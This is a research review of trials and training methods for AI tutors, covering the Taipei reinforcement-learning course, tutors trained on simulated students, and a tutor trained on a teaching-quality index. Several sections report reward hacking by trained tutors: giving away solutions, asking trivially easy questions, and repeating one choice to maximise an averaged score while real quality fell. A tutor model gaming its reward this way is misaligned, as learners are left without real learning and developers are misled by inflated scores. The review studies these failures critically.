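Nearly three quarters of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Some of the lost activity may be harmless, since a student who asks the assistant for a deadline does not need to open the course page. Missed quizzes and discussions seem less likely to be harmless.

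Course grades are a poor measure of unaided performance, though. Kulik and Fletcher refused to count them because teachers grade by different standards. With only 30 instructors randomized, a few strict graders in one group can shift the result. Where participation counts, skipping activities lowers a student's grade even if the student knows just as much.

### Trials that found gains

Other trials found the opposite. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared a custom AI tutor with a Harvard physics class built around student activity rather than lectures, in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*. Over two weeks, 194 students learned one topic with the tutor and another in class, half of them in the reverse order. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports that students learned significantly more in less time with the tutor, and felt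 more engaged and motivated.

This was a demanding comparison, because the instructors had refined the course over many years. The designers built the tutor on the same teaching principles as the class. The tutor replaced a lesson, whereas students used GPT Base to practice after they had already had one. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the researchers recommend such tutors for introducing difficult material, so that class time can go to advanced problem solving.

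Prepared help can also work for practice. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people math problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although learning gains did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hint.

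An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn, even without careful design. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use ChatGPT as they pleased. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Each difference equals 0.27 SD. Cheating was more common in the AI group, and by a rough calculation it could account for up to a third of the first difference.

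How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered. Those who let it do the work scored 0.54 SD higher on the first essay, but only 0.02 SD higher on a second essay written without it a week later. Those who used it to work through the material scored about the same as they would have without it on the first essay and 0.22 SD higher on the second, though that last estimate is imprecise. As with the fraction problems, students chose for themselves how to use it.

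Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments. The average was a gain of 0.18 SD, and the losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner. The Turkish result fits this pattern, because students who copied a solution skipped the activity that the exam would test. The Middlebury test covered facts and concepts, and students could pick up some of those even from reading an essay ChatGPT had written.

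Another difference is that the Middlebury session had a fixed length. Students who saved time on drafting had little else to do, so they spent more of the session reading. At home, they might have stopped working instead. Contractor and Reyes give this as a reason not to expect widespread AI use to raise learning overall, and the fall in course activity at Maryland is consistent with that.

### From measuring learning to rewarding it

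These trials compared existing chatbots, some with special instructions, and did not train a model on its learners' scores. They therefore show how well the measures work before anyone optimizes for them. Even then, some measures were misleading. Students scored higher in practice with GPT Base than with a textbook, and they did not notice that it had harmed their learning. Students can also fail to notice benefits. At Middlebury, students with ChatGPT had better test scores than the control group but did not rate their knowledge any higher.

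The most promising reward is an unaided test soon after the session, scored against a randomized control group. It takes minutes rather than months, and in Turkey it would have led a developer to reject GPT Base. Each test would need new questions that cover more than the tutor's own exercises, and people who don't build the tutor should write them. Otherwise training could exploit the gap that Kulik and Fletcher found. The developer should also reward the difference in final scores, adjusted for the pre-test, rather than normalized gain, which would lead the tutor to favor the strongest learners.

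Training on an immediate test rewards cramming, even if the test is good. Suppose one tutor's learners score 75 on the day of the lesson and 50 a month later, while another's score 68 and then 62. Training on the immediate test favors the first tutor, although the second tutor's learners do better a month later, which only a delayed test can show.

Delayed tests, transfer tests and broad standardized tests are therefore more useful as held-out measures than as training targets. Training needs thousands of scores, and these tests come too late or need too many learners to supply them. A test used to train the tutor also cannot provide an independent check on it. A developer could still use one of these tests to choose between two finished tutors, much as researchers in a Taipei programming course used an unaided final exam to compare two ways of ordering the exercises. The developer would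 then need a further test to confirm the choice, because the winner's score is partly luck.

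## The Taipei programming course

In 2025, about a thousand students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course on a platform that continually estimated how much each student had learned. For half the students, an algorithm used this estimate to choose the difficulty of the next practice problem, while the other half worked through a fixed sequence. At the end, everyone took a paper exam whose scores the algorithm never used. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, report that students with the algorithm did better. This is the clearest field evidence so far on the effects of optimizing for estimated learning instead of user approval. Some of the researchers also worked on the Turkish experiment, and The Hechinger Report notes that the team included some AI skeptics.

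### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The platform's estimate extends an older method, Bayesian knowledge tracing. Corbett and Anderson applied knowledge tracing to a programming tutor in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1992), and their *Knowledge tracing* (1994) became the standard reference. According to the course slides *KT Learning Lab 1*, Bayesian knowledge tracing is still the most widely used method of its kind in large systems.

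The method assumes that a student either has or has not learned a given skill, and it tracks the probability *P* that they have. Each skill has four parameters: the starting value of *P*, the chance that a student who knows the skill slips and answers wrongly, the chance that a student who doesn't know it guesses correctly, and the chance of learning it from one problem. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

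P(learned, given a correct answer) = P × (1 − slip) / [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

Suppose *P* is 0.4, the slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2. A correct answer raises *P* to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The student may also have learned something from the problem, so the method then adds a learning step. With a learning rate of 0.15, this step raises *P* to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. A second correct answer brings it to 0.95, a common threshold for moving on to the next skill. If the first answer had been wrong, *P* would have fallen to about 0.22.

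The learning step raises *P* after every problem, whether or not the student learned anything. The method usually counts only the first attempt at each problem and treats a request for help as a wrong answer.

In the Taipei course, right and wrong answers would have provided very little information about learning. Students could submit code as often as they liked and had to solve each problem before seeing the next, so everyone eventually got the right answer. Almost all students failed on the first try, often because of a syntax error. Standard knowledge tracing would have indicated no learning by any student.

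### Choosing the next problem

Chung and colleagues therefore estimated how many serious attempts a student needs to solve a problem. A language model read the history of each student's code and counted only submissions that changed the code's logic, ignoring those that just fixed typos or formatting. This count explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

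The knowledge state has three parts: the student's starting level, the ceiling they would reach with enough practice, and their learning speed. If *E* is the number of attempts the student currently needs on a reference problem and *C* is the number they would need at their ceiling, then after each problem

new E = C + (E − C) × e^(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

Difficulty runs from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). If a student needs five attempts now, would need one at the ceiling and has a speed of 0.2, an easy problem lowers *E* to 4.1 and a very hard one to 2.7. The formula assumes that harder problems always teach more.

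The system can't observe the three parts directly, so it estimates them with a particle filter. It keeps a list of candidate students, each with a starting level, ceiling and speed taken from earlier data, and gives each candidate a weight. Suppose two candidates have equal weight, and the first predicts 2.5 attempts on the next problem while the second predicts 5. If the student takes two attempts, that result is about three times as likely under the first candidate, so its weight rises from 50% to 75%.

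A separate model sets the initial weights by predicting whether the student will be a fast or slow learner. Its inputs include solving times, code edits and a score for how productively the student used the chatbot. The score rates asking for explanations above asking for answers. Given one fast and one slow learner, the model distinguished them correctly about 72% of the time, or 64% without the information that language models had extracted.

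Chung and colleagues rewarded the algorithm for matching difficulty to the student's current skill, on the theory that students stay engaged and learn best when problems are challenging but within reach. Rewarding estimated mastery itself would have led the algorithm to assign only very hard problems, because the formula assumes that harder problems teach more. The right difficulty is easy until the student has covered 40% of the distance from starting level to ceiling, medium until 60%, hard until 80%, and very hard after that. A match earns 1 point, and each level of mismatch subtracts 0.25. Under these rules, the student in the example would get three easy problems, one medium and one hard before the first very hard one.

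To choose a problem, the system simulates 50 possible futures for each of the four difficulty levels, looking ten problems ahead. It picks the level with the highest average total reward, waits for the student's solution, updates the weights and plans again.

### The exam results

Chung and colleagues randomized individual students, so both groups included students from the same schools. Everyone had the same lecture videos, problem bank and chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and had instructions not to give away answers. Each of the ten modules typically had 15 homework problems. The final exam lasted two hours, required handwritten answers without digital devices, and was marked by external graders. The researchers wrote the exam themselves from the instructor's materials, so it was independent of the algorithm. But it was still designed for this course, and Kulik and Fletcher found the largest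 effects on tests of that kind.

Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.156 SD higher than the control group, or 0.150 SD higher after adjustment for background, school and grade. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 0.01 to 0.30 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. On the exam's 100-point scale, the control group averaged 31.8 points and the algorithm group averaged 3.6 points more.

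Chung and colleagues equate this to as much as six to nine months of schooling, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* repeats the figure. The conversion assumes students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a school year, a rate from general benchmarks. I don't think the conversion means much for an introductory programming exam, and the 3.6 points are easier to interpret.

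Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students with prior Python skill gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). A fixed sequence may suit experienced students well enough, which would explain the gap, but the difference between the two groups narrowly missed significance (P = 0.066).

### More effort or harder problems

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the algorithm spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the exam gain came through this extra effort. Taken at face value, the results attribute the entire gain to it. When effort was measured by time, 0.185 SD of the gain came through effort and the remainder was −0.030 SD. When it was measured by attempts, the figures were 0.149 and 0.003 SD.

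The researchers warn that this does not prove causation, because they randomized the problem sequence but not effort, and keener students may both work longer and score higher. They calculate that moderate confounding of this kind would be enough to erase the mediated effect. Even if working longer did raise scores, an algorithm rewarded for time spent could choose tedious problems.

Harder problems also take longer, and the algorithm assigned harder problems on average. In simulations with data from a pilot course, the algorithm barely distinguished between fast and slow learners. The table shows the average difficulty over 15 problems, on the scale from 0 to 3.

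| | Fast learners | Slow learners |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with perfect knowledge of the student | 2.80 | 2.27 |
| The algorithm | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Fixed sequence | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The contrast was smaller in the real course, where everyone had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems per module. But the simulation raises the possibility that students benefited mainly from reaching hard problems sooner rather than from a sequence tailored to them.

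Chung and colleagues tested this using the pilot, which had assigned difficulty at random. Harder problems did not significantly raise exam scores, and they helped students with prior Python skill more than beginners, the reverse of the pattern in the main trial. This counts against the simpler explanation, but the analysis included only 28 students, and the estimated gain was 0.42 SD per difficulty level with a standard error of 0.36. A third group with a steeper fixed sequence would have given a much better answer.

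The trial also tested the algorithm as a whole, so it can't show how much the chat and code signals contributed. In simulation, removing the features extracted by language models lowered the average reward only from 0.942 to 0.935.

### How the optimization could have failed

Students can distort a tutoring system's estimates of what they know by gaming it, or exploiting its features to get through problems without thinking. They may request hints until one reveals the answer, or guess rapidly until something works. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) cites a series of studies that link more gaming with lower grades and less learning. In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) added simulated gaming to records from two tutoring systems and found that random guessing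 made knowledge estimates especially inaccurate.

Students had little to gain from most of these tricks on the Taipei platform. The chatbot withheld answers until students had made a real effort, the interface blocked copying and pasting, and trivial resubmissions did not count as attempts. A student who typed in a solution from another chatbot would have looked like a fast learner and received harder problems. A student who pretended to be slow would have received easier ones, but the minimum number of hard problems limited the benefit. The certificate depended on both the homework and the paper exam, and students who gamed the practice would have been unprepared for the exam.

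A logic tutor in *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) discouraged gaming in a similar way. It offered unrequested hints according to a rule too complex for students to guess, and many of the hints left part of the work to the student. Students who received these hints made fewer hasty hint requests than the control group. Chung and colleagues did not measure gaming directly, so some students in Taipei may have gamed the system, but not enough to cancel the gain.

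The estimates could also have stopped matching skill without any gaming. Students who get better at using the chatbot for help need fewer attempts, and the system would count this as progress in Python. The system also measures progress relative to each student's own ceiling, so someone who still needs five attempts after long practice can count as fully advanced and receive the hardest problems. The exam results show that such errors did not outweigh the benefits on average, though they may have hurt some students.

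The reward also had a weakness. When Chung and colleagues gave it to a different reinforcement learning algorithm in simulation, that algorithm learned to choose the hardest level every time. This may be because the published formulas assume that very hard problems teach so much that the simulated student is soon ready for them. For the student in the earlier example, choosing these problems from the start earns about 92% of the maximum reward over 15 problems. The simulated student also could not give up, as a real beginner might have. The researchers had to add a larger penalty for early difficulty.

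The deployed system had little room to exploit such weaknesses. It could only choose among four levels of problems that people had already checked, and it wrote none of the chatbot's words, so it couldn't raise its reward by flattering students or giving away solutions. Training a tutor's own replies creates many more opportunities of this kind. The researchers also randomly gave the chatbot one of three teaching styles and found no significant difference in exam scores between them.

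The estimated effect depends on which students are analyzed. Of the 1,047 who enrolled, 94 did not take the exam and 29 were in a classroom where a misunderstanding of the rules led to cheating. The researchers had planned in advance to exclude both groups. They also left out 154 seniors, which they had not planned to do. The seniors took an accelerated course, and technical delays meant that the algorithm worked for only about half of it. Including the seniors reduces the effect to 0.116 SD, which is not significant at the 5% level.

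There was a good reason to leave the seniors out, and the two groups lost nearly equal shares of students overall (26.7% and 26.2%). But 0.116 SD is closer to the effect the program actually had with its delays.

### Earlier attempts to order instruction

Researchers have tried to optimize the order of instruction since the 1960s, and by the end of 2018 they had run about 40 controlled experiments with reinforcement learning or closely related methods. In 21 of them, the optimized order beat every alternative. It succeeded most often in tasks like vocabulary flashcards (11 of 14 experiments), where each item is nearly independent of the others and psychologists already had good models of forgetting. When later material depended on earlier material, as it does in programming, no experiment clearly succeeded. Most of the successful experiments compared the optimized order only with a random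 one or with others that nobody had shown to work well.

Chung and colleagues chose a harder comparison, since many courses already go from easy to hard. In their survey of earlier trials, positive results often came with extra help such as teacher training, or concerned outcomes other than learning, such as completion rates. A large trial of personalized practice in Belize found no significant improvement in mathematics. One favorable result from Taipei does not outweigh this record, especially since its confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

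Some researchers have used measured learning as the reward itself. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen and colleagues (2020) trained a system to assign activities in an online course. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, the system's reward was based on each learner's raw gain over the course. The system compared favorably with two other ways of assigning activities on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout taken together. A short online course can supply such scores quickly, whereas the Taipei system had to use an estimate until the final exam.

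An estimate can look reliable in simulation and still fail with real students. Researchers working on a fractions tutor for fourth and fifth graders planned to give students the quickest problems first and skip skills the students seemed to have mastered. They tested this order on several models of student learning, most of which predicted a gain of at least one point on a 16-point test. In a trial with 220 students, those given the new order averaged 7.97 points and those given the old one averaged 8.12. The problems had been quick in the earlier data partly because students had reached them after a lot of practice. Students took much longer on them when they came first.

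## Tutors trained on simulated students

The Taipei algorithm only chose among four difficulty levels. A tutor that writes its own replies has far more options at every turn, so it needs far more feedback than real students can supply. In the main experiment below, a single pass through the training problems takes 80,000 tutoring conversations, eight for each of 10,000 problems. The eight conversations also have to start from the same point, which is impossible with a real student.

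Existing records are too sparse to fill the gap. Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Align Long, Plan Short* that cost, privacy and limited classroom access keep datasets small, and that the students who most need help are often the least represented. In one collection of English learners' essays that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used in *StudentSim*, the median learner wrote only three essays.

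Researchers therefore use another language model to play the student. This simulated student can hold any number of conversations, and researchers can reset it after each one.

### Rewarding the student's next attempt

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a math tutor this way. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size that could solve each problem in only 1% to 60% of attempts. Training repeats these steps:

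1. The student attempts a problem, or the tutor opens the conversation. They exchange up to 16 messages in total.
2. The student tries the same problem several more times, with the whole conversation still in view. The share of correct answers is the solve rate.
3. An LLM judge reads the conversation. It checks twice whether the tutor gave away the answer and twice whether the tutor helped in the way a good teacher would. The conversation passes only if it passes all four checks.
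4. The algorithm compares the eight conversations about that problem and makes the tutor's messages in the better ones more likely.

The reward for a conversation is

reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if any check fails, otherwise 0)

The researchers choose λ, the size of the penalty for stating the answer. Suppose the student's solve rate is 0.9 after the tutor states the answer and 0.6 after a good hint. With λ = 0, stating the answer earns the higher reward. With λ = 0.5, its reward falls to 0.4, while the hint's stays at 0.6.

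The table shows results on 500 new problems, with a different model judging whether the tutor gave away the solution.

| | Gain in solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

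Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution almost every time. The student tries the same problem again with the tutor's words in view, so it only needs to copy. Copying could also raise practice scores with GPT Base. Tutors trained with a low penalty also found subtler shortcuts, such as leaving the student only a sum like 2 + 3 to do.

A larger penalty generally reduced both the giveaways and the gain in solve rate, though unevenly, perhaps because of chance differences between training runs. A developer can't use the table to choose λ, because the experiment didn't measure how much each tutor teaches. The tutor with a gain of 21 points may teach more than the one with a gain of 36. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a delayed test on new material, and that they tested no real students.

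### Testing on a new problem

An obvious remedy is a better test. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) test the student on a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story. The student sees only its own earlier messages, so the tutor has to get it to write down reasoning it can reuse. The reward is the student's normalized gain over its solve rate before tutoring. The student model never changes, so it can't learn to inflate its gain by doing badly on the first test.

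The researchers also required the tutor to avoid factual errors and not give away the solution. A small tutor trained without these two rules gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the full method. Yet the student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. The student did about as well after copying a solution into its own messages as after working one out.

Real students seem to differ, since those who had practiced with GPT Base did worse on the Turkish exam, a similar kind of test. Training with a simulated student that loses nothing by copying can't teach a tutor to avoid that harm, so preventing it depends on the rule against handing over solutions.

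The simulated gain was also a poor measure of differences between tutors. The competent tutors all scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and two that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still scored 0.13 and 0.14. The tutor at 83% was the group's own from 2025. In the earlier tests, every version trained with a penalty had given away the solution in at most about a quarter of conversations. This test used a different setup and judge, so measured leakage evidently depends a lot on both.

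Training changed how the largest tutor taught in ways that the reward did not specify. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22% of its teaching moves, which is encouraging, but it stopped assigning independent work. Independent work helps students with later problems, and each training conversation covered only one problem.

### Rewarding the next reply

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used an even shorter horizon, the student's next message, in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. They collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a math conversation, some written by people and some by language models. For each reply, a version of knowledge tracing adapted to dialogue predicted the chance that the student's next message would be correct, and GPT-4o rated the teaching quality. The researchers weighted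 the two scores equally and trained a small Llama model to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

The predicted chance of a correct response rose to 0.65 with the trained tutor's replies, compared with 0.49 with GPT-4o's and 0.45 with human tutors'. GPT-4o rated the trained tutor's teaching about as highly as its own.

The trained tutor achieved this mainly by asking easier questions. In one conversation, a student was struggling to calculate the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit per half dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2, which raised the predicted chance of a correct response from 0.59 to 0.84. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but a student who answers "25" has shown only that they can halve 50. Because a reward for correct responses favors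 ever smaller steps, the quality rating has to keep the tutor from making them too small.

The 0.65 comes from the same predictor that supplied the reward, so it is not a held-out result. People played the tutors in the conversations, but GPT-3.5 played the students. Scarlatos and colleagues also asked two volunteers to rank replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct response. The volunteers favored the trained tutor on average, but their rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06).

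### How realistic the students are

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones. The researchers took conversations between middle-school students and human tutors, stopped each at various points, and had a model write the student's next message. They then compared that message with the student's actual one.

Given a prompt adapted from the one in the λ experiment, GPT-4.1 made the same type of move as the real student, such as offering an answer, only 50% of the time. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake 2% of the time. Smaller models trained on real conversations matched the type of move about two-thirds of the time, but the best of them reproduced only 8% of the mistakes.

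This is a strict test, since even an experienced teacher could not reliably predict a student's next mistake. A simulator could also be wrong about individuals but right about students on average. Its usefulness for training depends mainly on whether it ranks the tutor's options as real learning would. Suppose a guiding question helps 70% of simulated students and a worked example helps 60%, while for real students the figures are 30% and 50%. Training would then push the tutor toward the guiding question, which helps fewer real students, even if the simulated messages sound lifelike.

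There is reason to expect such reversals. A language model that fails a math problem has usually seen many like it in training, so a question may be enough to help it use what it already knows, whereas a twelve-year-old may not have learned the material yet. The two Zurich experiments used a weak model that makes real errors, which avoids having a strong model pretend to be confused but doesn't make the model respond to teaching as a child would. Adak and colleagues treat realistic responses to different tutor moves as a separate requirement, and warn that a simulator good enough for ranking problems by difficulty may be useless for evaluating a tutor that teaches through questions. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly ties validity to an explicit account of what the learner knows and how that changes, which fluent writing does not provide.

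### StudentSim

Yang and colleagues tried to make simulated students more realistic by training them on real learners' records. They used online chess games, essays by learners of English, and answers to math problems. Because each learner supplies little data, they first trained one simulator per subject on the records of 100 to 200 learners, then adapted copies of it to 60 other learners.

Each simulator received two scores from 0 to 1, one for fidelity and one for responsiveness. Fidelity measures how well the simulator reproduces a learner's own responses. In chess, for example, it is the share of new positions in which the simulator picks the move the player made. Responsiveness measures how often the simulator corrects a wrong response after reading a tutor's guidance.

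| | StudentSim | GPT-5.4 playing the student |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, chess | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Fidelity, English writing | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Fidelity, math | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness, chess | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Responsiveness, English writing | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Responsiveness, math | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The chess fidelity is impressive. It also exceeds the 0.45 scored by Maia2, a program built to predict human moves from a player's rating. In math, the advantage over GPT-5.4 is small.

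Responsiveness is harder to interpret because it measures how often the simulated student reaches the correct answer, rather than how closely it matches what the real student did next. In chess and math, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards and a chess engine or an answer key supplied the correction, so there was no real next response to compare with. If a real player would still fail to find the correct move after half of these hints, a perfect simulation of that player would score 0.5, lower than StudentSim's 0.91, while a simulator that always followed the hints correctly would score 1.

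The training records have the same bias, since each example of guidance ends with the correct response. The simulator therefore learns that guidance works. Yang and colleagues reply, correctly, that a simulator must react to guidance to be useful as a reward. Such a simulator can usefully test whether a tutor's guidance is clear enough for an attentive reader to find the right move, but many students are not attentive readers.

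### The chess tutor

Yang and colleagues then used the chess simulator to train a tutor. In each round, the tutor is given a position and the wrong move a real player made there, and writes guidance. The simulator uses the guidance to choose a new move. The tutor's reward depends on how much better the new move is than the original, as measured by the chess engine Stockfish. The training used the pooled simulator, not the copies adapted to individual players.

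Competitive chess players then rated guidance from three tutors without knowing which was which. The tutors started from the same model, but one received no reinforcement learning, one trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student, and one trained with StudentSim. Accuracy is the share of replies without a misleading factual error. The other two ratings are out of 5.

| | Accuracy | Guidance | Personalization |
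|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor got the best ratings, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a faithful and responsive simulator makes a useful reward. But the tutor's reward also had two parts that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. One penalized guidance that misdescribed the board, for example by naming a piece that wasn't there. The other scored whether the guidance followed the intended teaching style. The tutor's biggest leads were in accuracy and personalization, which are close to what these two parts rewarded.

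Yang and colleagues argue that the extra parts belong to the simulator because those parts read its internal representations, and outsiders can't access GPT-5.4's. But a developer could pair GPT-5.4 with separate checks for the same two things. A fair test would add such checks to both rewards or to neither. None of the three tutors was trained with StudentSim's move reward alone, so the ratings can't show how much the realistic student contributed.

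The style score may also have served the same purpose as λ did for the math tutor. A reward based only on the simulator's new move would encourage the tutor to name the best move, since that is the surest way to make the simulator play it.

The lead in guidance, the rating closest to teaching quality, is smaller. The averages come from 74 annotations by eight raters. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point and the annotations are independent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.16. The lead of 0.23 over the GPT-5.4 tutor could then easily be chance, and the lead of 0.32 over the untrained tutor is borderline. Some replies had three raters, which makes the annotations less independent. The accuracy gap is more convincing, with roughly 67 sound replies out of 74 for the trained tutor, against 56 and 53 for the other two.

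The raters judged the guidance, but no students used it to learn chess. The simulator could not have predicted learning either, because it models only one revision of one move. It doesn't carry a lesson over to the next game, so a tutor that explains a principle can earn the same reward as one that fixes only the current move. Yang and colleagues suggest simulating retention and forgetting next.

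### Evidence from real learners

No study up to November 2026 seems to have trained a tutor's replies on simulated students and then measured what real learners gained. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, only ten measured human learning, and one measured transfer or delayed retention. Chung and colleagues tested real students, but their algorithm only chose the problems. Comparing two finished tutors would take far fewer real students than training one.

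Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt in *Learning to Prompt*, working with a Dutch tutoring company. They trained a small model to choose among 20 sets of teaching instructions for the tutor, depending on the subject and topic, rather than retraining the tutor itself. Language models played motivated, mediocre and unmotivated students, and an LLM judge scored each conversation on 14 features of good tutoring. In simulation, the system scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the company's existing instructions.

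The advantage disappeared with real students. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 359 high-school students to the new system or the existing instructions, and the scores were 0.565 for the new system and 0.569 for the existing instructions. Students went on to practice exercises after 19.1% of conversations when the system used its preferred instructions, compared with 19.6% for the existing ones. When the system sampled more widely among the instructions, the figure was 28.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few students did the exercises, so the trial provides little evidence about learning.

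The researchers deliberately kept the simulated training short and continued it on live conversations, so the study was not a pure test of simulation. After simulation, the system favored instructions that had students explain the topic to the tutor. The live conversations with real students shifted it to warm, step-by-step coaching, perhaps because a language model playing a student will write out an explanation whenever asked, while teenagers often won't.

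## A tutor trained on a teaching-quality score

A developer can also score the teaching itself, without a real or simulated student. The LLM judges that checked the math tutors did this in part. Such a score needs only the tutor's output and a description of the learner. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, built one from well-known theories of learning, trained a model to raise it, and asked 31 educators to judge the result blind. The educators' ratings fell even though the score rose.

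### How the score works

The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index measures how well a teaching plan fits a particular learner. The tutor reads a story of about 100 words about the learner and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five decisions:

- how complex the content should be
- what kind of thinking the task requires
- how much support to give
- how the learner should engage with the material
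- which approach to the subject to take

Each decision has four options. For support, they range from directive guidance to leaving the learner mostly independent.

A language model wrote each story around five facts: what the learner already knows, how far they have progressed, whether they study with guidance, with others or alone, how demanding their goal is, and what type of subject it is. Fixed tables give every option a rating from −1 to +1 for each of two or three of these facts. The score for a decision is the average of the chosen option's ratings, and the score for the plan is the average of all 25 decision scores. The tutor also describes each choice in a sentence or so, but the descriptions don't affect the score.

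Suppose a novice wants to understand some basic material. For content, a foundational exposition gets +1 for suiting the goal and +1 for suiting a novice, so it scores 1 overall. A structured explanation, which is one step more complex, gets +0.5 on both and scores 0.5 overall.

### Why the best plan repeats itself

The five facts about the learner stay the same for all five activities. With only the two options above, the content scores look like this:

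| Content of the five activities | Average score |
|---|---|
| Exposition five times | 1.0 |
| Exposition three times, then explanation twice | 0.8 |
| Explanation twice, then exposition three times | 0.8 |

Each step up to the structured explanation lowers the score by 0.1, although someone who has already had three basic expositions is probably ready for it. Order doesn't affect the score, so a plan that gets harder receives the same score as one that gets easier.

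Better tables would not fix this. An average can't exceed its largest term, so whenever a score rates each choice separately against fixed conditions and averages the ratings, repeating the highest-rated choice gives the maximum score. Other plans can sometimes reach the same maximum. For a learner who has a misconception and whose goal is to apply or analyze something, the tables give two levels of content the same top score of 0.75, so a plan could alternate between them without lowering its score.

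In effect, the index assumes that the learner learns nothing from the first four activities. Many other scores are additive too. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes adding or averaging scores on separate criteria as the default way to turn a checklist into a reward.

### Training on the score

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz first tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 cases. It averaged +0.29, compared with about +0.18 for choosing options at random. Outsiders can't inspect Gemini's weights or retrain it on their own computers, so the researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model.

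For each of 589 cases, the researchers wrote a plan with the highest possible score and trained Qwen to imitate it. These plans always repeated one option per decision. Because the training didn't use reinforcement learning, Qwen copied the repetition from its examples instead of discovering it through a reward. The experiment shows what the highest-scoring plans look like, but not whether or how fast a model would learn to produce them if it were rewarded for the score.

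The educators all had degrees in education and were enrolled in a graduate program on AI and education. They rated Gemini's plans for 38 cases: the 30 on which it had scored lowest and the 8 on which it had scored highest. Several weeks later they rated the same cases again, without knowing that the trained model's plans had replaced Gemini's in the 30 low-scoring cases.

| | 30 retrained cases | 8 unmodified cases |
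|---|---|---|
| Index before | +0.05 | +0.59 |
| Index after | +0.42 | +0.59 |
| Educators' rating before (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 |
| Educators' rating after (out of 5) | 3.03 | 4.51 |

The small rise for the unmodified cases could easily be chance, so the educators had not simply become stricter. Qwen without the training scored +0.06 on the same 30 cases, so the gain in the index was not due to a starting score that was low by chance.

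In every case, the trained model chose one option for each decision and repeated it through all five activities. It did the same on 200 cases it had never seen, where its average score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the untrained Qwen. But on one of the five decisions, the kind of thinking a task requires, it prescribed repeated practice for all 200 learners, and the score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04. Gains on the other four decisions outweighed this loss in the average. The researchers write that the model reached the score's exact optimum in every case, but that claim is too strong, because the option it repeated was often wrong according to the index's own tables.

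The likely reason is that most of the stories didn't show how far the learner had progressed, which partly determines the right kind of task. Neither Gemini nor Qwen could reliably judge the learner's progress from the text, and neither could a simple statistical classifier trained on the stories.

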